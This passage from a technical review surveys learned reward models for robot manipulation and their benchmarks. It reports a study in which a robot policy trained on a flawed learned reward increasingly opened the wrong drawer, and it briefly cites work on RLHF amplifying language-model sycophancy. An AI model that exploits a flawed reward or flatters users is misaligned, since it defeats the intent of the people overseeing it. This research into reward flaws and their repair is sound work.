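XIRL therefore shows that a learned reward can still work on a new body, even one that can't use the old policy's output, but it leaves open how much better the reward does than a policy that can run on the new body. The change was also mild for the reward, because the camera, the blocks and the pink zone stayed the same, so a network that tracked only the blocks would have been enough.

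In a harder test, the reward came from real videos of people pushing an object, and the learner was a simulated robot arm. The arm again learned faster with this reward than with the environment's own sparse reward. The reward also did better than an earlier method that needed people to mark which frames of the human and robot videos matched.

### Rewards that take a written instruction

DVD needs a video of the desired task, and XIRL needs a separate reward for each task. Newer reward models take a written instruction, such as "close the door", and score how well a video of the robot matches it, so one model can serve many tasks.

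Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Video-Language Critic*, argue that a video reward model can learn from videos of any robot, since only the policy depends on a particular body. Their model learns to score a video higher with its own caption than with the captions of other videos. A second training term penalizes any drop in the score during a successful video, so the score should rise as the task advances.

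They tested the model on Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. For every task, they trained a policy from scratch on one of two rewards. The first was the true success signal alone, which is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The second added the model's score to that signal. Each policy trained for as long as a policy with a hand-designed reward needed to solve the task. This is a fair test of what the learned reward adds, since training time was equal.

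The gain depended on how far the reward had to transfer. A model trained on videos of all 50 tasks raised the average success rate on 25 tasks from 58% to 78%. A second model was trained only on Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of recordings from real robots that did not include the simulated arm or its surroundings. It raised the average to 63%, but both averages had standard errors of 4 points, so that gain could be due to chance. On the 13 harder tasks, it reached 72%, compared with 62%.

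Alakuijala and colleagues trained a third model on 40 of the Meta-World tasks and tested it on six others. Adding its reward to the true success signal raised the success rate from 39% to 58% on the two easy tasks, with a large uncertainty, and from 42% to 79% on the four hard ones. So the learned rewards transferred better to new tasks with a familiar robot and scene than to an unfamiliar robot and scene. But a learned reward that transfers badly can lower the success rate. Of five older reward models tested on the same six tasks, two did worse than the true success signal alone. Voltron reached 18% on the easy tasks and 35% on the hard ones, and R3M reached 2% and 24%.

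The reward always included the true success signal from the environment, so the learned model sped up the search for the goal but was never needed to detect success. Alakuijala and colleagues also didn't initialize any policy from one trained on other tasks, which would have been the natural comparison for a reward trained on other tasks.

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) transferred a policy and a reward together. It started with about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 tasks, and added about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment to the reward's training data. The reward model learns to estimate progress, with a target of $t/T$ for frame $t$ of a successful video with $T$ frames, and zero for every frame of a video paired with the wrong instruction.

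A model trained only on successful videos would have no examples of failure, the same weakness that made the fixed goal classifiers fail. ReWiND creates failures by playing videos backwards. If a video shows a gripper reaching a cup and then repeats the approach in reverse, the robot appears to drop the cup and move away. The training target falls as the video rewinds. Unlike VICE's failures, these don't depend on any particular policy. But they cover only one broad kind of failure, in which the robot undoes its own progress. A robot that carries the wrong object to the right place never goes backwards, so the model has to learn to reject that from the mismatched instructions.

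For a new task, the robot starts with a policy pre-trained on the old tasks and improves it through practice, using the learned reward. Zhang and colleagues report that ReWiND beat rival methods by a factor of two in simulation and made a pre-trained policy on a real two-armed robot five times as good. The fivefold gain compares the policy before and after practice in the new task, so it can't be attributed entirely to the learned reward. During practice, a person also told the robot when it had succeeded. The team considered counting any reward score above some threshold as a success, but although the scores could indicate progress, their range varied too much on unseen tasks for a threshold to detect success reliably.

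### Practice with no true success signal

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3-VL, a general model that answers questions about images, and trained it further on videos from 24 sources, including real robots, human hands and simulations. This produced three reward models. One estimates progress in steps of a tenth, one judges whether the task is complete, and one picks which of two images is closer to the goal.

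The test tasks came from ManiSkill3, a simulator that was not among the 24 sources. A policy trained by imitation succeeded in 55.6% of attempts. Wu and colleagues gave it about 768,000 further steps of practice with a learned reward as its only feedback. As a control, they repeated the practice with the original Qwen3-VL, which answered the same questions without the extra training on videos:

| Output used as the reward | Trained on videos | Original Qwen3-VL |
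|---|---|---|
| Progress | 58.9% | 54.4% |
| Completion | 57.0% | 57.6% |
| Comparison | 56.6% | 53.3% |

Practice with the progress reward raised the policy's success rate by 3.3 points, about two thirds of the 5.1 points gained from practice with the simulator's true reward. In the control, the same amount of practice with a poor reward left the policy slightly worse than before, so practice alone does not explain the improvement. The extra video training made no difference for judging completion.

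These are small effects, and their size is uncertain. Wu and colleagues trained only one policy for each reward and tested it five times, with results that typically varied by 1 to 3 points. Another training run might have changed the order. Three rival progress models gave 51.1%, 53.4% and 57.4% under the same conditions, so two of the three made the policy worse. (The 53.4% belongs to RoboReward, a general-purpose model for judging robots.)

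The progress model helped even though its estimates were poor. On held-out videos, it was off by an average of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. If those videos were sampled evenly from start to finish, as the training videos were, a model that always answered 0.5 would have been off by only 0.27. But a constant answer would be useless as a reward because every image would get the same score. The ranking of states is what matters for training, and on recordings of the simulated robot, the model mostly gave better states higher scores. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey of such models, also say that a reward may improve a policy without tracking progress faithfully.

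The policy also showed no sign of having learned to exploit the progress model. The model's scores separated good states from bad ones better on the policy's attempts after practice than on its attempts before. This may be partly because the practised policy produced more clear successes, which are easier to recognize. The practice was also short, so a longer run could still have found images that the model wrongly accepts.

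On two real robots, Wu and colleagues used the progress scores in a different way. The robot made 60 attempts at each of four tasks. They then duplicated the attempts with high scores, cut or discarded the others, and trained the policy to copy what was left. These are the numbers of successes in 60 test attempts:

| Task | Before | Selected by original Qwen3-VL | Selected by the trained progress model |
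|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into bowl | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| Can onto cube | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Open drawer | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| Tissue out of box | 5 | 57 | 53 |

The policy here learns only by copying, so a bad score can make it copy the wrong attempts of its own but can't draw it towards strange new images. With the can and the drawer, the choice of attempts mattered, because the policy got worse when the original model selected from the 60 recordings and better when the trained model selected from the same 60. With the tissue, either model's selection raised the number of successes from 5 to more than 50. Wu and colleagues did not include a policy trained on all 60 attempts without selection, which would have shown how much of that increase came from the extra recordings alone.

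## General-purpose robot reward models judged on real robot executions

If one reward model could judge any robot at any task, an engineer could move a robot to another kitchen without collecting new photographs and examples of failure or training a new classifier. Several teams now train models for this purpose. They test these models mostly by comparing their scores with human labels on recordings of real robots, which takes much less work than training a new policy each time.

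### RoboReward and its benchmark

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model that takes a video of a robot and the instruction, and grades the final state from 1 to 5. A grade of 1 means no relevant change, 3 means good progress with a major requirement violated, and 5 means the robot met every requirement.

Most of their 45,072 training examples come from Open X-Embodiment, whose recordings are nearly all successes. They made failed examples from these recordings in two ways, without filming anything new. One was to keep the video and change the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". The other was to cut the video short without changing the instruction. The remaining examples come from RoboArena, a project in which people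 scored the successes and failures of policies on one type of robot.

The benchmark has 2,831 further examples from 14 types of robot, and a person checked every grade. The error is the average distance between the model's grade and the correct one. If all five grades were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models, including these:

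| Model | Error, all sources | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (RoboReward 8B before training) | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B (RoboReward 4B before training) | 1.032 | 0.929 |

The first column probably makes RoboReward look better than it is. Outside RoboArena, the same relabelling and cutting produced the failures in both the test and the training data. When Lee and colleagues left the artificial failures out of training, the 4B model's overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena stayed about the same (0.797 against 0.806). So the artificial failures helped the model recognize other artificial failures but not natural ones, at least on the one type of robot for which the benchmark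 has natural failures. GPT-5 mini may also have an advantage, because it checked the grades before a person did.

The errors vary widely between sources. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place tasks, but 1.394 on a pair of arms handling a towel. Differences between robots can't fully explain this, because the error on the Franka arm alone ranged from 0.396 for pushing and turning objects to 1.200 for household tasks such as making coffee. Training Qwen3-VL 8B on robot data to produce RoboReward 8B increased the error from 1.085 to 1.394 on the towel tasks and from 0.700 to 1.200 on the household tasks.

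Lee and colleagues excluded the test's task descriptions from the training data, but every source in the test also supplied training examples. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model judges new tasks on familiar robots, often in familiar scenes. The error might be even larger on an unfamiliar robot.

### Whether accurate grades train better policies

Lee and colleagues tested whether a grading model's accuracy on recordings matters when it is used for training. They saved versions of the model at different stages of its own training and used each as the reward in three simulated tasks. Versions that graded held-out videos more accurately produced policies that succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.83. The grading model had trained on the same tasks, so this experiment did not test transfer.

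They then used a real robot arm in two settings that had not appeared in training. A policy trained on earlier recordings practised for 6,000 steps with one of three rewards, which it received only at the end of each attempt. These are the success rates over 20 trials:

| Reward during practice | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
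| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person's judgment | 75% | 90% |

The amount of practice was the same for all three rewards, so the quality of the judgment must explain most of the differences. The two models also rank in the same order as on the benchmark, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

The old policy almost always failed in the new settings while the reward still worked, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that rewards transfer better than policies. The training method, DSRL, leaves the old policy unchanged. That policy turns random noise into movements, and DSRL learns which noise to feed it, so training can only bring out movements the policy could already produce. With a person's judgment as the reward, this was enough for 75% and 90% success, so much of the old skill had survived the change of setting.

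### How Robometer learns from failed attempts

Progress labels like ReWiND's come from videos of successful attempts. Failed attempts have no such labels, because it is unclear how much progress a robot has made when it drops a cup halfway through a task. Robot labs have many recordings of failures, but a model trained only on progress labels can't use them.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, get around this by also training on comparisons. It is hard to put a number on a failed attempt but easy to say that a successful one is better. Their model starts from Qwen3-VL 4B and has three outputs: the progress at each frame, whether the task is complete at each frame, and which of two videos better follows the instruction. Training minimizes the sum of the three errors,

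$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{progress}} + \mathcal L_{\text{success}} + \mathcal L_{\text{preference}}$$

where the last term is $-\log$ of the probability that the model gives to the better video. The pairs come from three sources. Some contrast a success with a failure at the same task, others contrast videos of two different tasks, and the rest contrast a video with a partly rewound copy, as in ReWiND. The progress and success estimates at each frame use only that frame and earlier ones, so they are available while the robot is still moving.

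The training data contain over a million recordings from 21 robot bodies. For the test, the team collected 976 new recordings at three institutions, using six bodies (one of them the human hand), three of which were absent from the training data. They measured ranking with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly minus the share it ranks in the wrong order, counting only pairs of attempts at the same task that differ in quality. Robometer reached 0.64, which would mean 82% correct if there were no ties, while RoboReward 4B reached 0.50 and RoboReward 8B 0.47.

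Comparisons account for much of this. A version trained only on progress labels reached 0.31. Adding comparisons without failed recordings raised that to 0.54, and adding the failed recordings raised it to 0.64.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues did not calculate $\tau$ for familiar robots and scenes, so the size of any drop is unknown. They did calculate the correlation between the progress score and time in successful videos, which was 0.92 on familiar data and 0.94 on the new recordings. But a score that only measured elapsed time would have a correlation of 1, so these high values don't establish that the model can recognize progress in new settings.

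### RRM-Bench-1K: real failures and four kinds of misleading video

In the survey of robot reward models mentioned earlier, Liang, Lin and colleagues present a benchmark designed to distinguish task progress from elapsed time. RRM-Bench-1K contains 1,117 videos of learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five robot bodies, with up to three cameras. All the failures happened naturally. The labels record how much of the task is complete at each moment, so the correct score falls if the robot undoes earlier progress.

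Four groups of videos contain cases in which a robot seems to succeed, or in which a camera can't show whether it did:

- The robot makes the right motion without the effect, such as tilting a watering can that waters nothing.
- The robot handles an object well but chooses the wrong object or the wrong place, such as the wrong basket.
- The robot achieves part of the task and then loses it, for example by knocking over the shelf on which it has just put a book.
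- The camera does not show the part of the scene that decides the matter.

The study covers 27 evaluators. Some are specialized reward models such as Robometer and RoboReward, and others are general-purpose models given a written prompt.

The best evaluators were good at judging finished attempts. In 28 tasks, the robot completed more of the task in some attempts than in others. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model, gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt in 85% of these tasks, and Flora-Rewarder, a specialized model, did so in 75%. Choosing an attempt at random would be right in 44%.

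Detecting lost progress was much harder. Liang, Lin and colleagues divided the videos into one-second steps and kept the 17,381 in which the true completion changed. Completion rose in about 90% of these steps and fell in the other 1,702. They then checked whether the evaluator's score moved in the same direction as completion in each step.

Since falls are rare, an evaluator that never detects one would still be right about 90% of the time. The F1 score avoids this problem by combining two numbers. Precision is the share of reported falls that are real, recall is the share of real falls that the evaluator reports, and

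$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which is high only if both are high. The best F1 for falls from a single camera was 0.366, by GPT-6.1 Sol. When it reported a fall, it was right 74% of the time, but it missed three falls out of four.

As a control, Liang, Lin and colleagues included a predictor that ignores the video and always outputs "rising". Its F1 is 0.948 for rises and 0 for falls, an average of 0.474. Nine of the 18 specialized evaluators tested with one camera had a lower average. Many of them predicted falls that didn't happen. The median specialized evaluator predicted a fall in a quarter of the steps in which the robot was making progress.

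An evaluator can be excellent at one of these jobs and nearly useless at the other. The table shows how many attempts were fully complete among the tenth that each evaluator scored highest, next to its F1 for falls:

| Evaluator | Complete attempts in its top tenth | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 100% | 0.214 |
| RoboReward 4B | 93% | 0.072 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 90% | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87% | 0.366 |
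| Control (random choice; always rising) | 47% | 0 |

The low F1 scores of RoboReward and Robometer partly reflect how the study used them. RoboReward is meant to grade finished attempts, and its five grades are so coarse that its score stayed the same in 73% of the steps. Robometer received eight evenly spaced frames per video, and the study filled in the scores between them, so the scores could miss a brief slip between frames. A robot training on Robometer would instead query it again at every step.

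### Which losses the evaluators miss

How easily evaluators detect a fall in task progress depends on its cause. General-purpose models detected falls caused by dropped objects far more often than falls overall, but their detection rate for the 54 falls caused by misplaced objects was barely above their overall rate. Specialized evaluators did better on misplaced objects, but none detected more than half of these falls. Someone who ignores the instruction can still recognize a dropped cup as a setback, but will mistake a cup set down neatly on the wrong shelf for progress.

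Robometer detected 55% of the falls in which the robot lost something it had already achieved, and RoboReward detected none. There were only 66 such falls, from seven attempts, so these percentages are rough.

Hiding the decisive part of the scene lowered the scores of 24 of the 26 evaluators tested this way. None of them had a way to report that the view was insufficient. When the task was not visible at all, six of the seven general-purpose models asked to compare two neighbouring images still reported progress in more than half of the steps. On a subset of the recordings, providing three simultaneous views raised GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 for falls from 0.348 to 0.514, so some of its errors came from missing information.

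Evaluators make serious errors on ordinary robot behaviour in RRM-Bench-1K, before any policy has trained against them. The benchmark doesn't separate familiar scenes and robot bodies from unfamiliar ones, so it can't measure how much accuracy an evaluator loses in a new environment.

### Choosing finished attempts and rewarding single steps

These results matter for the claim about transfer because a reward has to do more than recognize a good result. To pick the best of 20 recordings, an engineer only needs the final scores to be in the right order. The attempts already exist, and no robot has adapted its behaviour to the evaluator.

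A score needs to be much more accurate when a robot trains on it at every step. Suppose a robot shelves a book and then knocks it down. If the score doesn't drop, the robot keeps its reward for shelving the book, and training doesn't teach it to be more careful. If the evaluator judges each change separately, the robot may even earn the reward again by reshelving the book. False drops in the score also do harm, because they penalize useful movements. Liang, Lin and colleagues therefore conclude that the harder a policy optimizes against a reward, the more faithful to the task the reward needs to be.

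If a reliable success signal is available, a progress score that depends only on the current state can serve as the potential $\Phi$ in potential shaping. Its errors can then slow learning but can't change which policy is best. This doesn't help if the learned model also has to decide whether the task is complete.

In *RoboStep*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested several reward models on 75 simulated tasks, training every policy from scratch with the same algorithm. Policies averaged 4.4% success with Robometer and 8.1% with RoboReward, neither better than the 8.8% achieved with a reward given only for completing the task. The tasks were solvable, since policies trained on the simulators' own rewards averaged 67.0%.

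The comparison comes from a team with a competing method, and it tested the reward models under hard conditions: they had to score simulated images of a policy that had barely begun to learn. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues instead started with a trained policy on a real robot, and further training with Robometer raised its success rate from 20% to 85% on one task. A policy that already succeeds sometimes produces attempts much like those in the reward model's training data, which may explain much of the difference.

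The method of Zhang, Yi and colleagues uses a vision-language model only to judge whether the robot has completed the current step of the task. Code with access to the simulator's exact measurements provides the reward within each step. The method achieved 49.0% success. They also added artificial errors to the judgments to measure their effect. When the judge wrongly rejected 30% of completed steps, success fell from 94.0% to 66.0%. When it wrongly accepted 30% of incomplete steps, success fell to 21.8%. Wrong acceptances do more harm because they move the robot on to a step it isn't ready for, whereas it can try again after a wrong rejection.

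### Judging and acting under the same change

None of these studies measures both how much accuracy a reward model loses and how much success a policy loses under the same change of scene or robot body. Lee and colleagues report the old policy's success in two new settings, but not how accurately RoboReward graded the attempts there. The tests of Robometer on new robot bodies don't include a policy trained on other bodies and then run on the new ones.

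Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, come closest. They trained a critic to pick which of two images shows more progress, using a policy's own successes and failures from the same starting positions. In simulated kitchens, the critic picked correctly in 93.6% of all comparisons and in 91.4% of those with objects that were not in its training data. Earlier progress models picked correctly 73% of the time when the images were more than seven seconds apart, but only 56% of the time when they were one to five seconds apart, where guessing gives 50%.

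In 18 simulated tasks, a critic of this kind repeatedly chose among five possible movements based on the simulator's images of their results. This raised the policy's average success rate from 43.6% to 49.5%, a smaller gain than the critic's accuracy might suggest. In one of the tasks, moving an object from the sink to the counter, success fell from 88.8% to 75.7%. Sudhakar and colleagues do not report the policy's success separately for objects absent from the training data of both the policy and the critic, so the critic's small loss of accuracy on new objects can't be compared with any change in the policy's success.

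## A robot trained on a learned reward that opened the wrong drawer

A benchmark of recorded attempts can show that a reward model mistakes a wrong placement for progress, but not what a robot learns from that mistake. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this by training a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with Robometer's score as its reward. The arm got better at opening the middle drawer, but it also opened the wrong drawer much more often.

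### Success and wrong drawers rose together

The cabinet's upper drawer was already partly open at the start. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. In most other failures, the robot achieved little.

The robot used a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a short sequence of movements. After training on demonstrations, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then had it practise for 5,040 more attempts. In the main runs, its reward was Robometer's estimate, at the end of each attempt, of the probability that the robot had done what the instruction asked. In the control runs, it was the simulator's own measurement of how far the middle drawer was open.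 The starting policy, the training algorithm and the amount of practice were the same. The table gives the changes in percentage points over 512 test attempts per policy:

| Reward used for training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's final estimate | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

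Both outcomes rose in all five runs on Robometer's final estimate, while the 1.6-point change under the completion signal is within the margin of error. An engineer tracking only the success rate would have seen it rise from 17% to 27% and had no reason to stop.

Robometer's published recipe rewards progress at every step and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related experiment on the same task, the estimate exceeded 0.6 in 89% of failures involving the wrong object, but in only 73% of successes.

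Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison in another drawer layout, with a policy that already had some training on learned rewards. Robometer again raised both success, by 8.4 points, and wrong-object failures, by 3.8. They also compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Of the attempts that had first failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 50 wrong-object failures became successes. The policy had therefore become better at opening drawers, including the wrong one, rather than switching from the right drawer to the wrong one.

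The trained policies behaved similarly on a physical arm, facing a real cabinet built to match the simulated one. They had no further practice there. Each row covers 120 trials:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained groups had nearly the same success rate but differed in how often they opened the wrong drawer. Each group had three separately trained policies, with 40 trials per policy. The policies trained on Robometer each opened the wrong drawer 9 to 11 times, and those trained on the completion signal each did so 3 to 5 times.

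### Why the accuracy check passed

Engineers also check a reward model before training by testing whether it separates successes from failures. A common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

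On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which looks good. But it was 0.914 for successes against other failures and only 0.539 for successes against wrong-object failures, close to guessing. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two:

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda\, A_{\text{wrong object}} + (1-\lambda)\, A_{\text{other}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. Here it was 72 out of 424, or 17%, so the easy cases dominate. If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

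Tests on real robots also suggest that AUROC is a poor guide to training results. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) trained a policy with Robometer and adapted versions of it, and compared each version's AUROC with the policy's eventual success. Across 15 combinations of reward and task, the correlation was 0.24, which could easily be due to chance.

The accuracy tests did identify the worst reward, unadapted Robometer on a cup-stacking task. Training on it cut success from 45% to 5%. Some cups were already stacked at the start, and Robometer estimated about 50% progress before the robot had moved any. The success rate revealed this failure but not the one with the drawers.

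### How optimization increases both outcomes

A standard model of this kind of training explains why both outcomes grew. The new policy should score highly without moving too far from the old one. Let $\tau$ be a complete attempt, $R(\tau)$ its score, and $\pi_0(\tau)$ its probability under the old policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse the objective

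$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{\pi}[R(\tau)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two policies behave identically and grows as their behavior differs more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a small $\beta$ means strong optimization.

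To find the best policy, combine both terms into one sum:

$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\Big[R(\tau) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\Big] = -\beta\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}}$$

Let $Z$ be the total of $\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$ over all attempts. Dividing by $Z$ turns the expression under the fraction line into a proper probability distribution and changes the sum only by a constant. The rest is $-\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and that distribution, which is largest when the two are equal. The best policy is therefore

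$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$$

Training makes each attempt more or less likely based only on its score. If a failed attempt on the wrong object scores the same as a success, training multiplies the probability of each by the same factor.

Here is an illustrative example with rounded, invented scores. Suppose the old policy succeeds in 17% of attempts, opens the wrong drawer in 14%, and fails in some other way in 69%. Successes and wrong-object failures both score 0.8, other failures score 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.5:

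| Outcome | Old share | Score | $e^{R/\beta}$ | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.8 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 33% |
| Wrong object | 14% | 0.8 | 4.95 | 0.69 | 27% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.2 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 40% |

Successes and wrong-object failures, which both score highly, nearly double as the other failures become less common. Stronger optimization doesn't help the robot choose the right drawer over the wrong one, because the ratio of successes to wrong-object failures stays at 17 to 14. With $\beta = 0.1$, the other failures almost disappear, and the robot opens the wrong drawer 45% of the time.

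When optimization is weak, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average of all attempts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs. In the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. Wrong-object failures scored slightly below successes but well above the overall average, so the condition predicts that they will become more common.

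If wrong-object failures score higher than successes, strong optimization eventually favours them. If their score in the example is raised to 0.9, weaker optimization ($\beta = 0.5$) still increases the success rate, to 31%, which hides the problem. Under stronger optimization ($\beta = 0.05$), the success rate drops to 14%, below where it started, which would make the problem visible.

The formula is an idealization because the training algorithm limited the size of each update instead of imposing this exact penalty, and it could produce movements that the starting policy never made. Luo and colleagues tested the formula by reweighting the starting policy's 512 attempts, choosing $\beta$ to match the increase in Robometer's score during training. The formula predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. Over eight training runs, the measured increases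 were 10.0 and 10.2. The formula was less accurate for some other rewards, in one case predicting a 27.7-point gain in success when the actual gain was 15.5.

They tested it more directly by freezing the policy and training only the choice among 24 fixed noise sequences as its input. With this setup, the formula exactly describes the ideal result for the drawer task. Across 26 settings on the two tasks, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. In one drawer run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Robometer scored wrong-object failures above successes for that policy, as in the example with a score of 0.9.

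### Predictions for three arrangements of cubes

The calculation needs only the starting policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could make predictions before training. In their second task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position. Half of its 48 demonstrations had stacked the decoy.

Robometer's scores also depended on position. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the correct cube, stacks made with the cube from the second position scored higher, whichever cube it was. With the decoy in the second position, stacking it scored 0.67 on average, compared with 0.55 for stacking the correct cube, so Luo and colleagues predicted more wrong stacks. When they swapped the cubes, the correct one scored 0.73 and the decoy 0.52, so they predicted no increase in wrong stacks.

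In a third arrangement, the correct cube was in the first position and the decoy was sometimes nearly red and sometimes blue. Blue decoys scored only 0.17 from the second position. Since the policy chose between positions in much the same way for both colours, the low scores for blue should also teach it to avoid the near-red decoy.

| Correct cube | Decoy | Prediction | Wrong stacks before | Wrong stacks after |
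|---|---|---|---|---|
| First position | Near-red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second position | Near-red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First position | Near-red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the two arrangements without an increase, training on Robometer raised success to 88% and 84%. Training on the true success signal eliminated wrong stacks in every arrangement. The same reward model with the same instruction worked well in one arrangement and failed badly when two cubes changed places, so a successful test in one scene is weak evidence that a reward model will work in another, even if the scenes differ only slightly.

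The resulting check takes little work. An engineer runs the starting policy a few hundred times, labels the outcomes, and compares the average score of wrong-object attempts with the average score of the attempts they could replace. Luo and colleagues used this comparison to make predictions in nine studies, and all nine were right. They made seven of those predictions before training.

However, the engineer has to work out which attempts compete with each other. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt, so the right comparison was with the overall average. Comparing it only with successes would have missed the problem. In the cube task, a wrong-object failure mainly replaced a correct stack, so the right comparison was with successes. Using the overall average would have raised a false alarm about the swapped cubes, because the decoy's 0.52 was well above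 the average of 0.34. The check also covers only mistakes that someone has thought to label.

### Putting the other objects back

Wrong-object failures increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point, so optimizing less would slow their growth but not prevent it. Luo and colleagues instead changed the images that Robometer scored. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's state, moved every object not named in the instruction back to its original position, and rendered the images again. If the robot had pulled out the upper drawer, the new images showed that drawer where it had started.

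The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes stayed almost the same, at 0.61. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and changed wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points, about the same as training on the simulator's completion signal. On the physical arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies. In the cube arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% with no wrong stacks.

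Re-rendering the images without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. A simpler rule, which cancelled the reward whenever another object moved more than 1 mm, failed with the drawers. The starting policy moved another drawer that far in 85 of its 88 successes, and training with the rule reduced successes to 25.

The repair needs no labelled outcomes, but it needs a simulator and a list of the objects that the instruction refers to. That list supplies the information that Robometer did not extract from the instruction. The repair is most useful when the relevant object is easy to specify but success is hard to measure. It is less useful for a drawer, because the engineer could reward the distance the drawer opens.

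### The reward model did not distinguish the drawers

Luo and colleagues located the error by rescoring 3,584 attempts with different instructions and everything else unchanged. These are Robometer's average scores:

| Instruction | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened only the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| "Open the middle drawer" | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| "Open the top drawer" | 0.75 | 0.60 |
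| "Pick up the cup" | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer could distinguish opening a drawer from picking up a cup. But when the instruction named the top drawer, it gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. RoboReward-8B made the same error.

The policy received only camera images and the robot's own measurements, not written instructions, so during practice the words "middle drawer" affected its behaviour only through the reward model. The robot got better at pulling drawers, but the reward model rewarded opening a drawer without specifying which one, and the policy learned that error.

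Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues had trained Robometer to reject videos of other tasks, but a model can often do that by recognizing the general type of action. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene. Realistic failures seem to help. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues adapted Robometer with five or ten extra recordings per task from each of several sources, mostly failures. Average success after training on three real tasks was 40% with the original model and between 60% and 73% with the adapted ones.

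Policies can make the same kind of mistake without any reward model. *InstructMove* (2026) tested π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy that takes written instructions, in scenes with similar-looking objects. When it failed to reach the right object, it usually lifted another one, such as a yellow lotion bottle instead of a lemon. The drawer policy also opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts before it practised on Robometer's scores, and practice raised that to 25%. Storing the goal in a reward model doesn't by itself solve the problem of linking words to objects.

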